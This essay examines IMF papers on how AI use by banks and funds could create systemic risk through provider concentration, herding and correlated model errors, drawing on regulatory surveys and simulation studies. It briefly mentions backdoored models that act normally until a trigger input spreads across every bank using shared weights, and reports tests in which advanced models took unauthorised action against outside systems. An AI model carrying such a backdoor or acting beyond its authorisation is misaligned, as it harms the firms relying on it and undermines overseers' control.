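# El Bachir Boukherouaa on AI and financial stability: herding, procyclicality and concentration

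## The two IMF papers and their case about financial stability

El Bachir Boukherouaa, a data and artificial intelligence (AI) specialist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), co-wrote two papers, in 2021 and 2023, about what could go wrong as banks, insurers and investment funds hand more of their judgments to AI. Both also cover bias, privacy and hacking. Their argument about financial stability is that many firms may come to rely on a few AI providers, reach the same judgments, and speed up booms and busts.

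In December 2023 Boukherouaa was chief of the Data and Economics Division in the IMF's IT department, according to the AI Summit New York's speaker page, *EL Bachir Boukherouaa*. The page lists big data, machine learning and predictive analytics among Boukherouaa's fields of expertise. Boukherouaa has continued to write about AI, most recently in Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues' *StatGPT* (2026), on AI and official statistics.

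Boukherouaa co-wrote both papers on finance. *Powering the Digital Economy* (2021) made the original case. Boukherouaa and Ghiath Shabsigh prepared it with six collaborators (Khaled AlAjmi, Jose Deodoro, Aquiles Farias, Ebru Iskender, Alin Mirestean and Rangachary Ravikumar), and it came out under two IMF departments, the one for money and capital markets and the one for IT. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2023), with Shabsigh as first author and Boukherouaa as second, extended the case to systems like ChatGPT. Both papers carry a notice that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management.

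### What the terms mean

Staff of the IMF, the Bank for International Settlements (a bank for central banks) and the Financial Stability Board (which coordinates national regulators) wrote the usual official definition of systemic risk for the G20 governments after the 2008 crisis. Their *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defines it as the risk of a disruption to financial services that arises from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the rest of the economy. The International Association of Deposit Insurers (IADI) uses the same wording in its glossary entry, *Systemic Risk*.

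Two details of the 2009 definition bear on Boukherouaa's argument. First, each firm has a reason to manage its own risk and return but not necessarily the effect of its choices on others, so a choice that is sensible for one bank can be bad for the system when all banks make it. Second, according to a footnote, a collapse in an asset's price counts as systemic only if it disrupts a financial service such as lending, however much money people lose.

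That footnote helps separate the two papers from a different worry about AI. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, published on the IMF's blog in October, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) name an AI-driven market correction as the first of three growing dangers. Their concern is the money invested in AI companies, including 14 circular financing deals since 2023 that involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, against $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. Boukherouaa's papers are about financial firms using AI, and their argument doesn't depend on the boom in AI shares. They overlap more with the blog post on cyberattacks, another of the three dangers, because Vamvakidis and Wu describe how an incident at a single cloud provider or software platform could spread through the financial system.

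A tail event is a rare and extreme shock, named for the thin end of a probability curve. Central banks use imagined tail events to test whether banks would survive them. *Possible pitfalls of a 1-in-X approach to financial stability* (2020), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, says the Bank describes the Annual Cyclical Scenario it used in these tests as a "tail risk" scenario and avoids putting odds on it. The post explains that history holds too few extreme events for anyone to estimate precisely how bad things could get. A model that learns from past data has the same difficulty.

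The 2021 paper uses "AI/ML" for artificial intelligence and machine learning, mostly meaning models that predict and classify. Credit scoring is the standard banking example. The model takes an applicant's history, or, for someone without a credit record, data such as bill payments, social media and search activity, and returns a score for the risk of default. Generative AI (GenAI) produces new content, usually text, and usually with a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of writing. One example in Shabsigh and Boukherouaa is Wells Fargo, which was building tools to process documents and write summary reports. They class GenAI as a subset of AI/ML, but its output is used differently. A bank's software can act on a credit score automatically, while a report affects decisions only if someone reads and believes it.

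### The channels in each paper

The stability argument takes up little more than a page in each publication. Boukherouaa and colleagues list six ways in which AI/ML could create systemic risk or carry it from firm to firm:

- AI/ML providers could become so important to the system that each is a single point of failure, a component whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it.
- A small number of third-party providers could make firms' risk assessments and credit decisions more alike, while concentrated data could produce herding (many firms doing the same thing at once) and unfamiliar kinds of data could produce models that fail in new conditions.
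- Automated lending and risk management could speed up procyclicality, the tendency of credit to reinforce the boom or slump it responds to, and also make it harder to see.
- In a tail event, algorithms that misjudge the risk could amplify the shock, spread it and get in the way of the policy response.
- Opaque models could leave firms unable to interpret or predict what the others will do.
- Technology could outrun regulation, often in the hands of providers whom regulators do not supervise.

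Shabsigh and Boukherouaa summarise part of this list and add four concerns that are specific to GenAI:

- Firms that decide on the basis of AI-written reports could herd and misprice risk if the reports echo public sentiment, above all in a euphoric market.
- Hallucinations, meaning false but plausible output, could spread through the financial system with the help of provider concentration.
- AI-driven trades could take on too much risk in pursuit of profit, AI investment advisers could herd, and AI-spread rumours could set off bank runs.
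- Attackers who manipulate a model's data could get it to generate false content that causes a panic.

Little of the 2021 list was new. The FSB's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017) had already covered dependence on third parties, new systemically important players beyond regulators' reach, and the possibility that uninterpretable models become a "macro-level risk". Boukherouaa and colleagues stated that they aimed to distil and categorise the risks, and they referred readers to a 2020 working paper by Gensler and Bailey for more detail on the channels.

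### Firms that cannot predict one another

Unlike the other channels, the one about opaque models would operate even if every firm used a different model from a different provider.

Counterparties, the parties to a financial contract, have to guess at each other's behaviour. Before a bank decides how much collateral to ask of a hedge fund it lends to, for instance, it wants some idea of whether the fund will sell into a falling market. The bank can work this out if it knows the rule the fund follows, but if the fund follows a complex machine learning model, the bank may have no way of working it out, and the fund's own managers may not know either. Boukherouaa and colleagues expect that other parties will find it hard to interpret or predict market strategies and economic policies based on such models. This would increase asymmetric information, where one side of a deal knows something the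 other does not.

The authors do not explain how this would turn into systemic risk. Lenders who cannot predict their borrowers could plausibly protect themselves by asking for more collateral or withdrawing credit, and all do so at the same time in a period of stress, but neither paper describes this or any other route. The authors seem only weakly committed to this channel. They call its effect on financial stability "uncertain", which they do not say of the other five channels. The table of risks at the back of the 2021 paper has four systemic entries, and opacity is not among them (explainability appears there only as a weakness of algorithms). The summary in the 2023 note also leaves the channel out.

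A firm that uses complex models might be unable to explain its strategy even if it is willing to. This differs from ordinary secrecy, which traders have always practised and markets have coped with. "Asymmetric information" is not quite the right name for the problem, since neither side has the information.

Boukherouaa and colleagues describe several partial remedies. Some methods explain a single output, such as why a model placed a sell order. Others build a simpler model that imitates the complex one, with no guarantee that it does so accurately. Explaining an algorithm also carries a risk, because outsiders who understand it may be able to manipulate it. A fund that explained its algorithm to its lenders could end up revealing it to rival traders as well.

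The channel also partly conflicts with the fear that firms' models will be too similar. Two banks that rent the same model can each roughly predict what the other will do by running their own copy. Both problems could occur together, because a bank may not know who else uses its model, but an increase in one would tend to reduce the other.

### What changed between 2021 and 2023

Shabsigh and Boukherouaa's opening paragraph on stability, which they present as a restatement of the 2021 argument, differs slightly from it. In 2021, Boukherouaa and colleagues attribute the similarity of firms' judgments to the concentration of third-party providers, since many banks buy from the same few sellers. In 2023, Shabsigh and Boukherouaa attribute it to the widespread use of AI/ML, without mentioning who sells it. The 2021 paper also connects out-of-sample risk, the risk that a model fails in conditions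 its training data did not contain, with the growing use of alternative data, while the 2023 paper connects it with the widespread use of AI/ML in general.

The difference is left unexplained and may come only from condensing the argument. But the two versions call for different remedies, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the other. If the cause is a shortage of providers, more providers should help. If the cause is widespread use, a bank could build its own model and still arrive at its rivals' answers, perhaps because all the models learned from similar loan records.

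The 2023 note still covers provider concentration, but less prominently. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa write that it would help hallucinations spread. They discuss it most fully in a footnote, where they add that heavy dependence on a few GenAI providers could create a "too-big-to-fail" problem, in which a company is so central that governments cannot let it collapse.

In 2023, Shabsigh and Boukherouaa add the argument that firms will be tempted to rely too much on GenAI reports, because these are easy and cheap to produce and no effective regulatory regime covers them. That reliance could in turn raise the risk of contagion. Elsewhere in the same note, they stress that GenAI produces texts rather than decisions, and that humans should decide and take responsibility. On that view, a bad report does harm only if people stop checking it, whereas an automated credit model can do harm directly. The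 argument therefore depends on a claim about how busy people behave, which researchers could study, but Shabsigh and Boukherouaa offer no study of it. Their separate concern about AI-driven trades assumes systems that act without a human in between.

### Evidence, benefits and advice

Neither paper contains a model, a dataset or an estimate of likelihood for any of these channels. Both papers discuss what could happen, and nearly every sentence on stability contains "could" or "may". Boukherouaa and colleagues take as a premise a "relatively high concentration" of providers, but they don't say how high it is or cite anyone who measured it.

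The nearest thing to evidence for the stability argument is a passage about COVID-19. Boukherouaa and colleagues report that machine learning models performed worse during the pandemic because they had not been trained for such an event. In the United States, aggregate credit scores improved during the acute phase of the crisis, amid record job losses and rising defaults, because the algorithms did not account for temporary relief measures. The models produced misleading results in a tail event, but to support the stability argument, the passage would also have to show that many lenders acted on the same error and made the slump worse.

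Boukherouaa and colleagues do put numbers on the benefits, all taken from other sources. They cite a consultancy's estimate that AI could be worth $1 trillion to banking, and research in which machine learning cut banks' losses on delinquent customers by up to 25 percent. They expect lower costs, better pricing of risk, better regulatory compliance and new tools for supervisors, all of which they consider good for financial stability. They also expect cheaper credit assessment to widen access to borrowing in countries without an established credit registry. AI/ML could make the system safer in some ways and more fragile in others, and they say that its effect on stability is "yet to be fully assessed".

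This explains why a paper full of warnings also advises regulators to "broadly welcome" AI/ML in finance while they prepare for its risks. The 2023 paper has a warier tone. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa were writing nine months after the launch of ChatGPT, when several large banks had reportedly barred their staff from using it. They too see great promise in GenAI, but they recommend approaching it with caution.

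Their requests to policymakers are modest. Boukherouaa and colleagues want clear minimum standards and guidelines for the sector, supervisors with the technical skills to apply them, and cooperation among financial firms, central banks and supervisors within and across countries. In 2023 Shabsigh and Boukherouaa also call for close human supervision in proportion to the risk, with more for a system that can make and execute decisions than for one that only drafts an analysis. They also ask the authorities to monitor firms' use of the technology more intensively.

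Most of this would make individual firms safer, but none of it directly limits how many firms may depend on one provider or how similar their models may become. Even close supervision of one bank's credit model would not reveal that forty other banks are using the same one. Only an authority that collects information from all of them could detect this, and neither paper specifies what such an authority should collect.

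## Dependence on a few AI and cloud providers

Boukherouaa and colleagues give their reasons for expecting a few dominant AI providers in half a sentence: AI/ML systems are highly specialised and have network effects. The rest of the case is scattered over bullet points in the 2021 paper and a footnote in the 2023 note. Put together, it has five steps:

1. Specialisation and network effects favour a few providers.
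2. Many financial firms come to depend on them.
3. When one provider fails, many firms are in trouble at the same moment.
4. The provider becomes too big to fail.
5. Financial regulators may have no authority over it.

Network effects are the weaker of the two reasons in the first step. A product has a network effect if it gets better as more people use it, and the paper doesn't explain how that would work here. Presumably a provider with more customers sees more data and trains better models. But according to the same paper, the confidentiality of banking data has slowed the spread of AI in banks, and a lender that keeps its loan records to itself doesn't help improve its supplier's model. Specialisation is the more convincing reason. Training a large model takes rare skills and a lot of computing, and it costs about the same whether one bank uses the result or a hundred do. Shabsigh and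 Boukherouaa accept that a private GenAI system may not be cost-efficient for a smaller institution, which would then have to rent one.

The third step can hold even if the shared provider is more reliable than anything the banks could run themselves. As an example with invented numbers, if twenty banks each have their own data centre, and each centre is down one day in a hundred, independently of the others, then three or more banks are down together on about one day in a thousand. The chance that all twenty are down on a given day is one in 10⁴⁰. Now suppose they all move to a cloud provider that is down one day in a thousand. Each bank's downtime falls by nine-tenths, so its risk manager would approve the move, but an authority responsible for all twenty might hesitate because every outage would now stop them all at once.

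Whether such a day counts as systemic depends on which systems the banks lose. Staff can write reports without a drafting tool, but if the payment systems stop, customers can't pay rent or wages, and the 2009 definition starts to apply.

The fourth step comes from the footnote in the 2023 note, where Shabsigh and Boukherouaa mention both operational disruptions at the few GenAI providers and a "too-big-to-fail" problem. These are different kinds of failure. Engineers can fix an outage, but a bankrupt provider shuts down unless someone pays to keep it running, and the government may do so if banks can't work without it. Lenders who expect a rescue have less reason to check whether the company is sound, which is the usual complaint about banks that are too big to fail. The boom in AI shares could matter to Boukherouaa's argument after all, because a provider that has borrowed against promised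 revenue could go bankrupt for reasons unrelated to its customers in finance.

Neither paper identifies cloud companies as a source of concentration risk. Boukherouaa and colleagues mention cloud computing as one of the advances that made AI practical for financial firms, and the 2023 note's table of language models lists Google and Microsoft as developers. Their concern is dependence on AI suppliers. Official bodies have since worried at least as much about cloud providers, where a failure can stop far more than a bank's AI.

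### Sharing a provider, a model or data

Banks that rely on the same provider, model or data source are exposed to the same outages, model errors or gaps in the data, respectively. Reducing one of these risks can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. Two of the cases below involve the cloud and open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that anyone can download and run a copy.

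| Twenty banks with | Outage at one host | Error in one model | Gap in the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different models on one cloud | Stops all twenty | Affects one bank | Affects every bank whose model used the data |
| The same open-weight model, each on its own machines | Stops one bank | Affects all twenty | Affects all twenty |
| Different models on separate machines, trained on the same loan records | Stops one bank | Affects one bank | Affects all twenty |

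When the shared cloud fails, everyone notices immediately, but until then the banks' judgments are as varied as their models. If the shared open-weight model underestimates the risk of some type of loan, operations continue, all twenty banks may make too many such loans, and they may discover the mistake only when the loans default. Boukherouaa and colleagues also describe poisoned models that behave normally until a special input triggers them, and that may be undetectable. If the published weights are poisoned, the same input would trigger the model at every bank.

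Open weights free a bank from depending on the developer, because the bank keeps its copy of the model even if the developer goes bankrupt, has an outage or withdraws it. But many banks would run their copies on rented machines, and a bank that rents from a big cloud company still depends on that company. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on a bank's own data, would make the banks' copies differ somewhat, but they would all start with the same weaknesses.

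A second supplier helps with outages if it runs on a different cloud from the first and has room for all the customers who arrive at once. The bank also has to test the second model in advance, since it will give different answers. If the two models assess a borrower differently, that can alert a human to look more closely. In a November 2026 report, described in Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, the trade body techUK argued that British finance needs control and choice but does not need to own its technology. That seems right for outages, if firms can switch in practice.

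Neither remedy does much about dependence on shared data. Misleading American credit scores during the pandemic may be an example. A second supplier would not have helped a lender much if both suppliers scored borrowers from the same payment records.

Shabsigh and Boukherouaa describe data ownership as heavily tilted towards established companies. They present synthetic data, which an algorithm generates to imitate real data, as a possible cheaper alternative for everyone else, but warn that it can reproduce the gaps and biases of the original. Banks that each generate their own synthetic data could therefore still share the same flaws.

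### How concentrated the suppliers are

British regulators have since measured the concentration that the 2021 paper assumed. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) survey financial firms every two years. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three companies accounted for 73 percent of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44 percent of the model providers and 33 percent of the data providers. Concentration was highest in cloud computing, which Boukherouaa's papers barely discuss, and much lower in the models they do discuss. The data figure may also understate the overlap in data for language models, because their developers draw on much of the same public text whether or not a bank buys data.

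The regulators published the next survey in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) and Wraight report the main results:

| UK survey | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top three providers' share of cloud relationships (2026: cloud and computing) | 73% | 79% |
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality AI systems | 35% | 53% |
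| High-materiality share of all AI systems | 16% | 7% |

The rise from 73 to 79 percent may not be a real increase. The regulators caution that the respondents and the scope changed between surveys, which limits direct comparison. The figure also doesn't measure how exposed the firms are. If twenty banks each use one of the three big clouds, and each then adds another of the three as a working backup, the top three's share is 100 percent before and after, but every bank can now survive the loss of one provider. To measure exposure, regulators would have to ask firms which services would stop if a given provider failed, and for how long.

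High-materiality systems, which firms rate as most important, are a better measure of dependence. Multiplying the last two rows of the table shows that those from outside suppliers fell from about 5.6 percent of all AI systems to about 3.7 percent. Their number still grew because, according to Wraight, firms had more high-materiality systems than in 2024, and outsiders supplied a larger share of them. The percentage fell because firms added many systems of lower importance. Operations and IT made up about 31 percent of the total, and no other area made up more than 11 percent.

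For now, the sudden loss of an AI model would probably disrupt a lot of office work but relatively few core services. DIGIT's figures on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, support this. About 80 percent of the firms that answered the full survey had deployed agents, but no more than 9 percent expected to use them within a year for tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments. Firms do expect this to change. Today, 40 percent rate critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern, and 63 percent give that rating for the next one to three years.

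Only 24 percent of firms reported deep knowledge of the third-party AI systems they used, compared with 77 percent for systems they had built themselves, and 81 percent relied on vendors' assurances and on contracts. All these results come from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full survey, and ten firms account for 43 percent of the AI systems.

The evidence from the rest of Europe is better on how many firms use AI than on how many suppliers they share. Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). In the foreword to the European Central Bank (ECB) *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026), ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić writes that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" amplifies operational risk. In an earlier ECB article, *The rise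 of artificial intelligence*, Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) wrote that the risks may increase if AI tools are widely used and if their suppliers are concentrated. High adoption meets the first condition but does not show that suppliers are concentrated.

The November review includes a longer study, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), which draws on surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and recent research. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports a finding that strengthens the third step of Boukherouaa's argument, that the same technology can expose firms to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. For example, if a bank rents a model to screen for fraud and a fund rents the same model to pick shares, an outage would disrupt both. The study also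 describes indirect exposure through the companies that financial firms lend to or invest in, whose businesses AI is changing. It cautions that the surveys are not directly comparable, and calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers.

The twenty banks above don't solve the problem themselves because none pays for the damage that its own move to the shared cloud adds to an outage. That damage is an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the party causing it. ESRB (2025), a December report by the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, analyses AI partly through externalities. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a policy note based on the report, describes the method as examining how the properties of AI interact with known sources of systemic risk, despite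 uncertainty about AI's longer-term effects.

### Outages and attacks

On 19 July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. This is the best-known recent failure of a shared supplier, though it did not involve an AI model. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft, of which banks lost about $1.15 billion. These loss figures are the insurer's estimates, not losses that the banks reported.

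The outage supports the third step, since one supplier's mistake reached many firms within hours. It also shows the limits of self-hosting, because the update crashed machines on companies' own premises too. It is much weaker evidence of systemic risk, because the New York and London stock exchanges kept trading and large banks can absorb a billion-dollar loss. A longer failure in a payment system could do more harm, but this case can't show how much more.

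Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), is more worried about attacks than about accidents like CrowdStrike's error. At the end of August, he warned ministers about the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models (Bailey, 2026, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). According to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, Bailey asked financial firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". The letter followed tests in which advanced models took unauthorised action against outside systems.

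This danger differs from the one in the 2021 bullet on single points of failure. An attacker who finds a flaw in widely used software can attack many firms at once while the software's maker keeps operating normally. It also changes what a bank should rehearse, because a plan to move to a backup supplier may work when one bank is in trouble but fail when all its rivals are making the same move.

### Which providers regulators can oversee

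Financial regulators have traditionally dealt with suppliers through the firms that use them. They can ask a bank how it manages its cloud contract, but they have had little direct power over the cloud company. In discussing cybersecurity, Boukherouaa and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: regulators could extend their requirements to AI-specific threats and oblige both providers and users of AI applications to have safeguards.

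Britain and the EU have since gone further. Under the UK's critical third parties regime, the Treasury designates companies whose services underpin the financial system, and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee the resilience of those services. The rules took effect in January 2025 but apply only to designated companies, and for more than a year the Treasury designated none. A parliamentary committee said the reason for the delay was unclear and urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*.

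The Treasury has now chosen Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle for oversight, which was due to begin on 13 July 2026, according to Wraight. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, justified the regime in much the same terms as the 2021 paper, saying that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system". Financial firms remain responsible for checking their own suppliers, which is hard for the many that depend on vendors' assurances.

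The EU addresses this dependence through the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Financial firms must keep a register of all their technology contracts and give it to their supervisors. Three European supervisory authorities use the registers to identify critical suppliers, which they can then inspect and make recommendations to. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Boukherouaa's papers leave out an authority that can see when many banks depend on the same company. The EU's system comes close to providing one, although the registers won't necessarily show which model each bank runs.

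Neither list included a company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft develop models too, but Britain designated them through their cloud and regional subsidiaries. Either regime could in principle cover a model developer that became critical enough, and the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* mentions work with industry on concentration risks from model providers. The EU's separate AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models but doesn't require them to keep banks supplied.

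The fifth step of the argument is therefore out of date for the largest cloud companies in Britain and the EU, but still largely true of the specialist AI developers that the two IMF papers mainly discussed. Designating those developers would help with outages but would do less about shared errors, because the rules in both regimes mainly cover keeping services secure and running. A model can run without interruption and still misprice the same loans at every bank that uses it.

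## Herding among firms that use similar models

If twenty banks all turn down the same borrower, they may be copying one another, reacting to the same bad news, or using models with the same flaw. Boukherouaa's papers use "herding" loosely enough to cover more than one of these.

Herding in the strict sense is imitation. An investor has some private information but sees what others are doing and follows them instead of acting on it. Hansen and Lee (2025) define herding this way in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper. Imitating others isn't always foolish, since they may know more.

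Investors who react to the same news can appear to be herding. If a company admits to fraud, for example, investors rightly sell its shares. Economists call this "spurious herding" because the investors are not copying one another.

In correlated error, firms that share a model or its training data make the same mistake at the same time, without watching one another and without any news to justify it. More varied models could reduce these errors, but they wouldn't stop everyone from selling after news of a fraud, which is a reasonable response.

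The 2021 paper is mostly about correlated error. Boukherouaa and colleagues call the effect of concentrated data "uniformity (herding)". "Uniformity" is the better word, since banks with similar models can reach the same conclusions without knowing what the others are doing. Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey make uniformity a central concern in a 2020 working paper that the 2021 paper cites. They argue that the spread of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) through finance may make the system more uniform and interconnected, and leave gaps in regulation written for older methods.

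In 2023, Shabsigh and Boukherouaa also consider herding through imitation. If an AI-written report absorbs public sentiment during a market boom, a bank that relies on it is indirectly following the crowd, perhaps while believing that it has bought independent analysis. In a footnote closer to the 2021 argument, they warn that AI investment advisers could inadvertently lead many clients to buy or sell at the same time, causing large market dislocations. This could happen without clients imitating each other, because they all get their advice from the same source.

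### Counting independent judgments

Suppose that n lenders each estimate the loss rate on some type of loan, and that their errors have the same typical size, σ. Let ρ be the correlation between any two lenders' errors. At ρ = 0 one lender's mistake says nothing about another's, and at ρ = 1 they all make the same mistake. The variance of the lenders' average error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m fully independent lenders it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judgments that the n lenders are worth:

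m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to twenty lenders of equal size, with invented figures for the typical error in each lender's estimate (2 percentage points) and their total lending ($500 billion).

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Independent judgments | Typical error of the average | Typical misjudged losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 0.45 points | $2.2 billion |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.16 points | $5.8 billion |
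| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.90 points | $9.5 billion |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit of having many lenders. At ρ = 0.3, any number of lenders provides the equivalent of at most about 3.3 independent judgments.

Correlation becomes dangerous when the shared judgment is wrong and the loans based on it are a large part of the lenders' business. Each lender is as accurate in the bottom row as in the top one, and if the shared judgment is right, all twenty make good loans. If it is wrong but the loans are a small part of their business, they lose some money and keep operating.

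A shared model may also be more accurate than the ones it replaces. If adopting it raises ρ from 0.3 to 0.9, its errors have to be about 39 percent smaller for the twenty lenders as a group to be no worse off, but a single lender has reason to switch for any improvement.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Nobody has published ρ for banks' AI models, but there are measurements for large language models (LLMs). In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 LLMs. They measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, since two good models will agree on right answers anyway. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, pairs that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten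 options per question, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. A bank that hires a second supplier as a check may therefore get a less independent opinion as models improve. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

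Kim and colleagues ran a test closer to lending than multiple-choice questions, in which 20 LLMs rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation of errors was about 0.65. Twenty lenders with that correlation would be equivalent to 1.5 independent lenders. The correlation is probably somewhat too high, because they measured errors against human ratings, so a human rater's misjudgment counts as an error shared by all the models.

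They also simulated a job market in which each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen LLM and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if each employer had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the gap is due to error. A borrower who applies to 20 banks could be rejected by all of them in the same way.

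### Do models follow the crowd?

Hansen and Lee tested imitation directly by repeating a 2009 experiment with LLMs as the traders. Cipriani and Guarino had run the original with 32 financial professionals. An asset starts at a price of 50 and, if there has been news about it, is worth either 0 or 100. Informed traders get a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. They see the earlier trades and decide whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A trader who buys despite a bad signal because others have been buying is herding.

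In one version, everyone knows there has been news and the price takes full account of earlier trades, so traders do best to follow their own signals. The professionals did so in 46 percent of their decisions and the LLMs in 61 percent. The professionals herded about 5 percent of the time, and the LLMs never did.

In the other version, the market maker, who sets the price, doesn't know whether there has been any news. The price therefore lags behind what the trades reveal, and following the crowd can be profitable. The slides that Hansen and Lee presented under the same title in June 2026 give these results:

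| Share of decisions | Professionals | LLMs | LLMs with guidance on maximising profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Herded | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |

The middle column is not reassuring, because the LLMs avoided herding by overlooking the information in earlier trades. In one round, the price stood at 62 after four buys and one sell. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only the signal's 70 percent accuracy to calculate that the asset was worth 70 on a good signal and 30 on a bad one. With the earlier trades included, the correct values were 96 and 83, so buying was the better choice on either signal.

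When Hansen and Lee added guidance on making the most profitable decision, the models herded in almost half of their decisions, far more than the professionals had. Hansen and Lee regard this guidance as a stand-in for the fine-tuning that financial firms would probably do, so the 0 percent result is a poor guide to how a trading firm's system would behave. The four models are also old by now, and Hansen and Lee caution that later generations may behave differently.

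Another variation showed that the LLMs had inherited the association of green with good news and red with bad. They followed their signals 98.5 percent of the time when the colours had those meanings, but only 50.8 percent of the time when the colours were swapped. With the swapped colours, they traded the wrong way on both signals in a quarter of decisions. Models that learned from human writing could share many such associations, and a firm might not think to test for them.

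### When the right choice depends on others

A firm sometimes has to guess what its rivals will do. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studies this with a simulated investment fund. Thirty of the fund's 50 investors choose whether to redeem their shares now or stay.

An investor who redeems gets 1. Staying pays more when economic fundamentals are strong, but each redemption forces the fund to sell assets at a loss, which the remaining investors bear. If fundamentals are at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, an investor who stays gets 1.20 if nobody else redeems and about 0.79 if the other 29 do, so the better choice depends on the other investors. Below 0.5 it is always better to redeem, and above about 0.77 it is always better to stay.

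Anand and colleagues ran the game with two kinds of AI. One kind, Q-learning algorithms, learns by trial and error, keeping a score for each action and adjusting it after every payoff, here over 500,000 rounds. When staying carried no risk of default, the Q-learners all switched from redeeming to staying at about the same level of fundamentals. The researchers then added a chance that the fund would default and pay nothing, but kept the expected payoff the same. With that risk, the Q-learners all redeemed even when fundamentals were strong.

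In the May summary *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. A default lowers the score for staying, so the algorithm stays less often and seldom collects the good payoffs that would correct the score. The algorithms' errors are correlated because they learned by the same method and had the same kind of bad experience, even though they shared no provider or historical data.

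The LLM investors were copies of one model, DeepSeek's R1, with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero. They all redeemed when fundamentals were weak and all stayed when fundamentals were strong, with or without default risk. When fundamentals were in between, some redeemed and others stayed. Their written reasoning contained different predictions about the other investors, because the instructions gave no grounds for expecting one outcome over the other. When each copy received a slightly different private estimate of the fundamentals, their choices became more alike, because each then had a basis for its expectations.

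So one model with one prompt can produce different actions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of LLM trading agents, also reports that agents don't reliably repeat a decision given the same inputs. This variation offers some protection against uniform behavior, but only when the choice is finely balanced. The copies of R1 all redeemed when they had a clear reason to do so.

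Mixing models doesn't guarantee stability either. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, placed 15 LLMs in a simulated market where six agents at a time forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. The asset's fundamental value is 60, but the forecasts move the price. If the average forecast is 120, the price comes out at 117, so agents that share an error see a price close to their forecast.

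When some models traded with copies of themselves, prices settled at the fundamental value, while other models produced bubbles with prices above 300. Results in markets with a mix of models varied widely between runs, and bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of agents used models that produced bubbles when trading with their own copies. The more advanced models responded to trend-followers by following the trend themselves, which could increase their profits but also make prices more volatile. Requiring firms to use different models might therefore reduce correlated errors without preventing this kind of imitation.

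### Evidence from live trading

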